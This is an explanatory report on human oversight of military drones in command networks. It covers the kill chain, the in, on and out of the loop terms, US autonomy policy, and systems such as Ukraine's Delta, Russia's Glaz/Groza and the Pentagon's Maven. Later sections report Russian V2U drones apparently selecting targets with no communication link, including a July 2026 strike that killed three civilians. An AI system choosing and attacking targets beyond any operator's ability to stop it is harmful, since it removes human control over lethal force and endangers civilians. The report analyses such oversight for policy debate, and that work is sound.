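# Human oversight of military drones inside command networks

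## What does it mean for a drone to be part of a command network?

A military drone is an aircraft that flies with no crew aboard. Some drones carry weapons; many carry only cameras, radar or radio receivers. Drones became famous over Afghanistan and Iraq, where a crew on the ground flew one aircraft and watched one video feed. Armed forces now connect drones to one another, to other weapons, and to software that sorts the data the drones collect and assigns tasks. Each connected drone is a node in a network. A node is any machine, program or person that senses, processes, decides or acts. Overseeing such a drone means overseeing a process that runs through many nodes, most of which do not operate the weapon.

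### Command, control and the kill chain

Command and control (C2) is the military's term for the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Command is a designated officer's authority to order a unit to do something. Control means checking and correcting the unit's activity to keep it in line with the order. C2 includes radio nets, map displays, staff officers and rules about who may authorise artillery fire near a village.

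The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, gives the usual six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Roughly, someone notices an object, establishes where it is, follows it as it moves, decides to strike it and with what, attacks, and checks what happened. The list grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that the line became an unofficial slogan and that "engage" and "assess" were added later.

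*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example of how fast the chain could already run in 2003. At about two in the afternoon on 7 April, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by three o'clock there was a large crater at the target. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. Either the report was wrong or he had already left, and speeding up the later steps could not have fixed that.

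According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, targeting needs a commander's oversight and draws on planners, operators, intelligence staff and military lawyers. The doctrine separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets that are found too late to include. Networks of drones and software could help most in dynamic targeting, where there is little time to act. The role of software is also growing. Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

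### From one pilot to a network

The idea of linking military forces in a network is older than the drones that now depend on such links. In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" in which sensors, command systems and precision weapons would work as one. Two years later Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka brought the idea to a wide military readership under the name network-centric warfare. A ship or aircraft that fights alone can strike only what its own sensors pick up, but when sensors, decision-makers and weapons share a network, one unit can strike what another has seen. The theory also held that better links would lead to more sharing, which would give everyone a better common picture and allow units to coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders from above.

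Dick Cheney, then US vice president, cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq as proof that networks sped up attacks. In the 1991 Gulf War, he said, planners usually needed up to two days to get a photograph of a target, confirm its coordinates, plan the mission and brief a bomber crew. By 2003 they could send images and coordinates to aircraft already in flight. Critics pointed out that a network spreads false information as readily as true. The sociologist Charles Perrow warned that same year that forces dependent on data links would have little to fall back on without them. Neither concern slowed the programme much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that makes AI central to the same goal of linking "sensors and shooters", with the Maven Smart System as the main software.

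An older remotely piloted drone has a pilot who steers it and usually a colleague who points its camera. They watch the same video, talk to a commander who can clear them to fire, and release a weapon from the aircraft they are flying. A networked drone may have no such pilot. Its video goes into a shared data store, where software merges it with radar tracks and radio intercepts. A program may send the drone to its next search area. What the drone finds may lead to a strike by a howitzer or another unit's drone, and the people who fire may never have seen the original video.

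For the longer term, the Mitchell Institute favours kill chains built from separate, linked systems because it considers them more resilient and harder for an enemy to defeat. It also wants the US Air Force to buy more crewed aircraft that can complete a kill chain alone when communications fail. The drawback of a distributed chain is that no single crew sees all of it.

Software can operate at two levels in such a network. Onboard autonomy covers the functions a drone performs itself, such as navigation or target recognition, without a live link to a person. The orchestration layer sits above the individual drones, merging their data, assigning tasks and coordinating many platforms. As a rough test, whatever a drone could still do with its radio link cut is onboard autonomy.

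Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates go wrong when they treat such systems as one category, because the systems raise different concerns. Some drones have only "last mile" autonomy, in which software completes the final part of an attack within limits people have already set, or takes over as a fail-safe when the link drops. The main concern there is reliability, since the software may hit the wrong target. Software that nominates targets for people to approve can make the same mistakes, and people may also leave the weighty choice of whom to attack to the software while formally keeping that choice for themselves. A swarm, meaning a group of drones that coordinate with one another under limited human steering, fits neither category neatly. Its drones may keep coordinating after losing every link to the command post, though no single drone directs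 them.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose a brigade is defending a river crossing. An unarmed scout drone circles over an orchard on the far bank. At the brigade's command post are an analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser and a commander with authority to approve strikes, all working from information the orchestration layer puts on their screens. Ten kilometres away, an operator has two small attack drones ready, and a howitzer battery is also in range. The standard six steps group three decisions under "target", so this example divides the orchard strike into seven steps.

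*Detection.* Image software on the scout marks three warm, vehicle-sized shapes at the edge of the trees. The orchestration layer matches them to a radio signal that another sensor picked up there an hour earlier. A person may be watching the video, but nobody watches all of the command post's dozen feeds. The more important human contribution came before the flight, when the analyst drew the search area and set the software's confidence level for flagging an object.

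*Identification.* The software labels one shape as a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.87, and the other two as trucks. The analyst can confirm the label, correct it, or send the scout round for another angle. The analyst can also check what the labels leave out, such as whether the trucks are civilian, whether the launcher is a wreck, and who is in the farmhouse 150 metres away. On a busy night, the analyst may just accept the label.

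Nomination means putting the launcher on the list of targets that the brigade proposes to strike. Software can do this by rule, such as one that puts any launcher in range at the top. The targeting officer can add, remove and reorder entries. Software used this way is a decision support system, meaning that it recommends and a person formally decides.

*Choice of weapon.* The software compares the available weapons. The howitzers could hit the orchard in three minutes but would throw fragments towards the farmhouse, while the attack drones need nine minutes and carry smaller warheads. It recommends the drones. The targeting officer can accept the recommendation or overrule it because of something not in the database, such as recent ambulance traffic on the track beside the orchard.

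*Approval.* The commander sees a map, a short clip, the label and its score, and an estimate of the risk to the farmhouse, and hears from the legal adviser. The commander can say yes, no or wait, and in this case approves an attack on that launcher, within a box drawn around the orchard, in the next twenty minutes. The software assembled the material and sends the order to the operator. In another brigade, a commander might have set a standing rule in advance, and the software would then pass on the order without fresh approval.

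*Attack.* The operator launches both drones, marks the launcher on the screen and watches them fly. Two kilometres out, jamming cuts the link. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone automatically in the last part of an attack, keeps the lead drone on course for the launcher. The operator could have called off the attack before the link failed, but now nobody can.

In the assessment step, the scout films the smoke. Software compares before-and-after pictures and proposes the entry "destroyed". The analyst has to judge whether the entry is right, whether anyone at the farmhouse is hurt, and whether to recommend a second strike. If the software proposes "damaged" instead and a rule turns that into a new target nomination, the chain starts again with very little human effort.

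### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for the human's role refer to a loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in.

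American policy uses other terms, which come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive in 2026. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subset of the autonomous category, though people often list the three as separate levels. Its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The core definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

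Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes that "in the loop" roughly matches semi-autonomous and "on the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised. The American categories differ by who selects the target. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The orchard strike is semi-autonomous by that test, even though software contributed to all seven steps and nobody could stop the strike over the last two kilometres.

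The drones' classification would change if the commander instead approved an attack on "any rocket launcher in the orchard during the next hour", even if the drones, software and officers stayed the same. The Department of Defense accepts only a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, as a "specific target group"; a type of target does not qualify. The attack drones would therefore be picking the target themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons, or operator-supervised ones if the operator had a working link and could halt the attack.

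Harder cases lie in between. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted by a reconnaissance aircraft twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The commander chose that formation as the target, but it no longer exists, and the policy doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

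These labels are also hard to apply to real weapons. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more disputed. Its maker, STM, says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described possible attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without any data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous. STM rejects that reading. Both cases suggest that a label describes how a force uses a weapon at least as much as what the weapon can do. Weapons that arguably meet the technical definition of autonomy have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's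 Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters by itself.

A single label also flattens the people. The loop terms refer to engagements, but if they stretch to cover each person's own task, the original orchard strike looks like this:

| Person | What this person settles | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether the vehicle is a launcher | On: the software's label stands unless the analyst changes it |
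| Targeting officer | Which target and weapon go to the commander | On: the ranking and the recommendation stand unless the officer objects |
| Commander | Whether to strike | In: nothing launches without a yes |
| Operator | Whether the attack continues | On until the jamming starts, then out |

The whole strike counts as "human in the loop" because of one row. The label applies whether the commander spent four minutes on the video and questioned the analyst or spent eight seconds on an icon and a score of 0.87.

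In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws a different line, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. In the orchard strike with the four-minute commander, the AI is plainly support. The case of the eight-second commander is harder to classify, since almost everything that commander knows about the target came from the software. The directive is of limited help here because it covers only weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms such as the scout, and probably much of the command-post software.

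### Two standards for human control

The loop terms convey little about the quality of a person's involvement, so governments and campaigners argue about broader standards. Two phrases dominate this debate and are easy to confuse.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, shape and be answerable for the use of force, not merely be present. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since built a theory of responsibility around it. In September 2025, 42 states advocated it in a joint statement, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. The term still has no agreed definition, and the United States objects that it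 is subjective and ambiguous.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its policy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment, but it does not require a person to approve every engagement. Although the United States complains that other wording is vague, it has deliberately left "appropriate" without a formal definition. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, it said that the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which the weapon operates.

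Other countries use terms from both vocabularies. NATO's principles, as The Cove describes them, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" in another. The Cove's article treats the phrases as closely related because the same law of armed conflict underlies them all. It finds that they differ in the procedures, training and record-keeping each implies.

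That is fair as a point of law, but it understates how the standards differ in what they cover. The American standard mainly concerns the system and the arrangements around it. The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and a weapon that finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise, the weapon must break off or request more input. People can exercise their judgment early, when they design the weapon, write the rules or choose where to switch it on. Meaningful human control concerns what people understood and could still change. As Liu and Xu note, it need not mean constant hands-on control, but it does require understanding and a working way to intervene.

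Meaningful human control and the American standard can therefore lead to different conclusions about the orchard. A commander might satisfy both by studying a day of footage, knowing that the farmhouse is empty and approving an attack on any launcher found there in the next hour, although nobody approves the individual engagement. If the commander instead takes eight seconds to approve an attack on the single launcher, a human is in the loop by every definition, but on most readings this falls short of meaningful human control. Whether it meets the American standard depends on whether eight seconds of judgment was appropriate for a launcher that might have been about to fire, and the directive sets no minimum time.

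## Which command networks link drones today, and what do they automate?

Several armies now run networks that could support parts of the imagined strike at the river crossing. Ukraine's is the most complete. Russia's best-known system does a narrower job, and the United States has several overlapping programs. In all three countries, software now does much of the searching, copying and calculating, but people still approve most attacks. The main exceptions involve software on the drones themselves, as some Russian models now appear to choose targets with nobody watching.

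### Ukraine's Delta

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The volunteers belonged to a group named Aerorozvidka, and CEPA's *The Heart of War* dates their first version to 2015. The Ministry of Defence took the system over in 2023, and the wider defence sector had officially adopted it by August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reports that a year later the government ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta as their only operational tool for exchanging data. Practice may differ from the order, since Janes, a defence publisher, has described the timetable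 for full integration as unclear and a rival program, Kropyva, as popular.

Delta takes in reconnaissance drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor readings, electronic-warfare data and allied intelligence. Civilians can add sightings through a chatbot. According to CSIS, the developers connected these modern sources first and older military equipment, such as a Polish artillery control system, only later.

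James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the system at work in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. Vezha, Delta's video tool, shows an operator thirty live feeds, chosen by unit and area from a much larger pool. A program called Avengers scans connected video in the background, and an alert flashes when it detects a probable vehicle. The operator looks at the object, labels it as specifically as the evidence allows ("car", "howitzer", "unknown") and publishes it to a shared map layer. The entry includes the coordinates, the time, the image and the handle of whoever reported it.

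From then on, everyone with permission sees the same entry. An analyst can correct the label, and a strike crew can work out whether it has the range and the right payload. The commander responsible for the area can approve an attack under authority that a higher headquarters delegated in advance. Anyone with doubts can message the crew that saw the vehicle.

In the orchard strike, the orchestration layer ranked targets and recommended a weapon, but in Andreasen's account people do most of that themselves. Delta automates the first look at the video, removes the need to retype coordinates, and lets several people work on one target at once instead of passing a report up and down a hierarchy.

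Delta also helps prevent radio interference between drones. Hundreds of small drones over one stretch of front compete for frequencies and can knock out one another's signals. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible* describes a planning module, Mission Control, that prevents this interference among first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using the drone's own camera. Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* reports more than 150,000 simultaneous views of drone video streams.

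Nobody could watch all of that closely, which is the argument for Avengers. The Ministry of Defence says it detects 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, at about 2.2 seconds per item. That is useful, but the figure is the ministry's own and comes without a false alarm rate, so a supervisor can't tell whether an operator reviews two alerts for each real vehicle or twenty. The figure also covers only what is visible, and armies at war hide their equipment.

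Andreasen cites one exercise as evidence for this arrangement. At a training centre in Germany, a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit using Delta stopped an American armoured brigade. The Ukrainians also had specialised crews, years of combat experience and commanders with permission to act at once, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of the result came from the software. Andreasen considers the lesson mainly organisational.

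### Russia's Glaz/Groza and Svod

Russia's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, spent two decades on standards for one automated command system that would link every level of the force. Frontline troops still lacked a working version when the full-scale war began, so they plotted targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that someone later circulated a copy of AlpineQuest with spyware in it and that the Russian authorities banned Discord.

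An unknown developer built Glaz/Groza in response to that gap, and pilot versions seem to have reached units in early 2024. Glaz ("eye") runs on the drone operator's controller. When the operator puts the crosshair on an object and clicks, Glaz works out the object's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate's tablet. Groza ("thunderstorm") runs on that tablet. It uses stored firing tables to calculate the range, direction and elevation for the guns, and a fire direction officer passes the mission to the crew. After the first shell lands, the drone operator clicks on the point of impact, and Groza calculates the correction.

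CSIS estimates that Glaz/Groza cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Militarnyi's *Russian Army Implements Glaz/Groza Command and Control System* puts the time a gunner needs to aim at two to four minutes. The system saves time through faster calculations and fewer garbled voice messages. A person still finds the target, decides to fire on it and sends the order. Glaz/Groza covers less of the kill chain than Delta, but the part it covers is closer to the firing of the weapon.

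More recent versions also reserve frequencies, plan drone routes and keep an inventory of drones, because Russian units had been jamming their own aircraft. Adoption seems to have been uneven at first. Babaiev's *Russia developing new Glaz/Groza system for combat coordination* relays an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, that soldiers at the front were still relying on other communication systems. By August 2025, CSIS had found reports that drone units and artillery batteries used the system routinely. The administrators distribute updates through Telegram groups, and hackers broke in. Militarnyi's *Hackers Breach Russian Glaz/Groza Combat Control System* reports that they replaced part of the map with Ukrainian flags, which were easier to notice than a subtle edit would have been.

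Svod is more ambitious and harder to assess, because most of what is known about it comes from announcements. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025, with field trials due that autumn and mass production to follow. NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* describes a shared picture built from reconnaissance feeds, map overlays and the status of units. United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, drawing on an analysis in Forbes, adds satellite data and calls the system a decision-support tool for tactical commanders. If that description is right, a person would still choose the action. CSIS could not establish whether Svod is a new design or a reworked version of an earlier tactical system that failed in the field because of unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming.

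Russia is meanwhile collecting data for more automation. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict. The software links each operator's footage to a personal identification number, so instructors can follow the operator's progress and developers can train recognition models on the footage.

### How many people does one drone strike take?

A typical Ukrainian or Russian attack with a single FPV drone currently takes three to six people, according to CSIS. Each drone involved has a pilot. Another operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, so saving even a little labour per flight would free many people.

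The same paper estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. This figure is often cited but less certain than it looks. For Russia, CSIS's study of Russian command systems traces it to an interview with Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces, who said drones carried out "up to" 80 percent of fire missions. His figure is an upper limit on missions flown, not targets destroyed, and his branch benefits from a high number. The general picture of heavy drone use is still sound enough. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones at Ukraine, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

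### The American systems

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, covers more of the middle of the kill chain than Delta seems to. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in surveillance video and analysts could stop watching screens. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven merged data that would otherwise be spread across eight or nine systems. The user turned an object on the map into a detection and moved it into a workflow with a few clicks. The software then proposed courses of action and helped to identify the best weapon or aircraft. The user selected an option and sent it on for execution in the same program.

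In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg designated Maven a programme of record, which gives it its own budget line, and set the end of September as the deadline for the transition. Bloomberg Government noted that every American combatant command was already using it. The number of users has climbed from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and Poland signed a contract for the software in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

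Much of the growth followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Harper reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate doesn't show what share of the targets Maven's software nominated or how long anyone spent checking each one, and drones were only some of the weapons used.

A former senior defence official rejected the conclusion that AI had run the war. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the same official distinguished between a platform that shares information and one that exercises command. Staff can use Maven to generate targets for people to review. They could also start running the targeting itself from Maven, which the official considered "a big deal". CJADC2 stands for Combined Joint All-Domain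 Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all its services.

Maven is less suited to managing large numbers of drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it was designed for intelligence and targeting, whereas a force with thousands of drones also needs software to plan missions and keep aircraft out of one another's way. In Andreasen's experience, Maven has not given local crews a common workspace like Delta's. An American drone crew may report a target by voice, send a screenshot to a staff section, and wait while someone types the coordinates into one system for the command post and another for the artillery. Both critics are also advocating policy changes. Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, and CSIS wants a government-owned software layer that works with any manufacturer's drone, along with a legal definition of autonomous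 weapons that covers command software.

The Army's answer is Next Generation Command and Control, which it launched in July 2025. Two industry teams are building prototypes, one led by Lockheed Martin and the other by Anduril, a younger defence company. CSIS expects the programme to add to the fragmentation because the Navy and the Air Force have integration projects too. In May 2026 the Army brought contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado to work intensively on getting their products to exchange data. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has told senators that Delta puts every drone, sensor and weapon on one network. This slightly overstates Delta's reach, as Andreasen notes that some Ukrainian drones with onboard recognition software never connect to it.

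Manufacturers also sell orchestration software, such as Anduril's Lattice and AeroVironment's AV_Halo COMMAND. CSIS complains that each product coordinates only its own maker's aircraft, so a brigade that buys from two firms may end up with two networks and a soldier relaying information between them.

The US Air Force is also developing jet-powered drones to accompany crewed fighters, under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. A fighter pilot would give such a drone a task, and the drone would fly itself. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril made their first test flights in 2025, whereas Ukraine and Russia already use their systems every day.

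### How much do the drones decide for themselves?

CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia is closest, but later in the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are consistent if they refer to different thresholds. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find the target and choose how to attack it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a crude drone could meet it without having end-to-end autonomy.

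Most of the autonomy in daily use is terminal guidance. All mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood attack drone that originally cost around $300, have some basic form of it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the operator picks a target and locks on, and the software then follows a moving patch of contrast in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The software doesn't distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone.

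Ukrainian firms sell comparable functions as add-on modules, which are small chips with software and sometimes a camera. The modules can handle target recognition, navigation or the final approach, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes them as fitting anything from an FPV drone to a long-range one. According to Andreasen, experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last seconds by hand instead, because they hit more often that way and notice when the tracker has locked on to the wrong object.

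The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, is a more serious case. The best evidence about it comes from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence listed the parts of a captured V2U. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), they included an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module, which is powerful enough to run image recognition in flight. They also included a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly the drone over the mobile network. That version could therefore operate either autonomously or under a pilot's control.

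CSIS reports that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Nobody could have chosen a target for the later drones during flight or called off their attacks, because they could not receive commands. They also had no communication link for a jammer to disrupt.

A missing radio doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, though, because a person might have picked a fixed target before launch and loaded pictures of the route. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s. The recognition software is better evidence. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images. Calibre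 Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* accepts that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its makers trained the models well.

A strike on 6 July 2026 strengthened the case considerably. Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), attributed the deaths to a drone guided solely by an experimental AI system. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage with its recognition software unencrypted. The Insider adds that researchers found terrain images on the module, and code listing the categories of object the system was to recognise and attack. A weapon that selects its own targets would be expected to store such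 a list, which a weapon flying to a single preset point would not need.

Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Ukraine held the wreckage and has a stake in the finding, but Russian officials claim much the same capability. In August 2026 a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, described growing use of FPV drones with AI modules that find and strike targets on their own, according to *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

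*«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article by Скубей (2026) for the Russian state broadcaster RT, cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky. He named the V2U and a new Molniya as autonomous Russian drones and acknowledged that Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a large scale. Each of these speakers may have a reason to exaggerate, but they agree, and their claims match the hardware.

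This is a change from mid-2025, when ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine-learning functions still required an operator's general guidance. That judgement remains fair for most drones at the front, but it is now hard to maintain that a person chooses the target for every drone in combat. The number of exceptions is unknown, and neither the wreckage nor the speeches provide it.

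### Swarms, and an operation that only looked like one

Evidence for drones that coordinate with one another in combat is thinner. In the most cited incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign of group decision-making. It also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, though it acknowledges that it inferred this from images. But pilots may have been directing some or all of the seven, because the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems.

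Russian industry has promised much more than that. From 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt promoted a combat aircraft that would manage up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that the company ever fielded such a swarm, and CSIS's contacts in the Ukrainian military had not encountered one. By 2023 Kronshtadt had turned to another manufacturer for the software. The state conglomerate Rostec now advertises a swarm of Supercam reconnaissance drones that is still in development. United24 Media's *Russia Develops Coordinated Drone Swarm System Based on Supercam UAVs* reports what Rostec hopes the swarm will do against air defences.

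Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Strategy Force Solution develops ‘mother ship UAV' with 300 km range* describes a carrier drone that, according to its manufacturer, is meant to fly about 300 kilometres and release two FPV drones, with AI-enabled targeting. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), citing work by CSIS, describes growing Ukrainian use of swarming in combat, with software taking on more of the coordination. It names no program and gives no count of operations, so the scale of that use is unclear.

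The size of an attack doesn't show whether the drones coordinated themselves, either. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases across several time zones with roughly 100 small drones. Its agents had smuggled them close to their targets in wooden containers and released them to strike together. According to the Lieber Institute, each drone reportedly had its own pilot, though an observer might have mistaken the attack for the work of a swarm. People coordinated the strikes through months of planning and a shared timetable.

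## Where in the network is the decision to strike made?

The planners of Operation Spider's Web chose which airbases to attack long before any pilot saw a bomber on a screen. Most drone strikes develop over a shorter period, but they also depend on earlier decisions. By the time a commander approves an attack, other people have decided which kinds of object count as targets, what confidence score the software needs to trigger an alert, what the rules of engagement allow and how the drones divide up the work. These people range from officers on the same shift to programmers who will never hear of the strike. The final approval still matters because it is often the last chance to refuse, but the commander can choose only among the options left by the earlier decisions.

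### The trigger and the targeting process

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes military targeting as a long procedure in which the release of the weapon comes late. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, attended military targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. People arguing about autonomous weapons often assume that control lies with whoever releases the weapon, but she thinks this is the wrong place to look.

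NATO's version has six phases. A commander turns political guidance into military objectives, and staff develop a list of targets that would serve them. Other staff match each target with a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander then approves the list and assigns the targets to units. In the fifth phase, the units plan and carry out the attacks, and in the sixth, analysts assess the results. The whole kill chain, from "find" to "assess", takes place in the fifth phase.

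Ekelhof focuses mostly on target development. Staff start from broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, that NATO's political council has approved. Analysts work out how the enemy's system fits together and where it is vulnerable, which can take months. They check that the intelligence is right and that each target does what they think it does. Then they ask whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's aims, and what would happen if nobody attacked. The remaining targets go to a board, and the commander decides which to put on the final list. Ekelhof argues that target selection really happens in this phase, before anything is launched. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She doesn't vouch for the figure but accepts the point behind it.

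*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, tests the trigger theory on a crewed aircraft, where it ought to work best. In its example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot gets a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended weapon and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and doesn't gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis.

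The campaigning organisation Article 36 has argued that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without real awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. By that standard, the F-16 pilot may not have control. Ekelhof replies that armed forces spread control across many people at many points, which she calls distributed control. She would rather ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, and suggests that whether this one operator has meaningful control may be the wrong question.

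Her case does refute the claim that control always lies with the person at the trigger. It is less reassuring about networked drones, because people in the F-16's chain of command had studied that particular compound and picked the aim points. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that nobody does this. The surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or exactly when and where the force will fall. If the brigade at the river crossing has a standing order to attack any launcher that appears in the orchard, the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander have shared the work much as Ekelhof describes, but none of them has chosen a particular launcher. So when the person at the trigger doesn't make the decision, whether anybody else has made it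 depends on the network.

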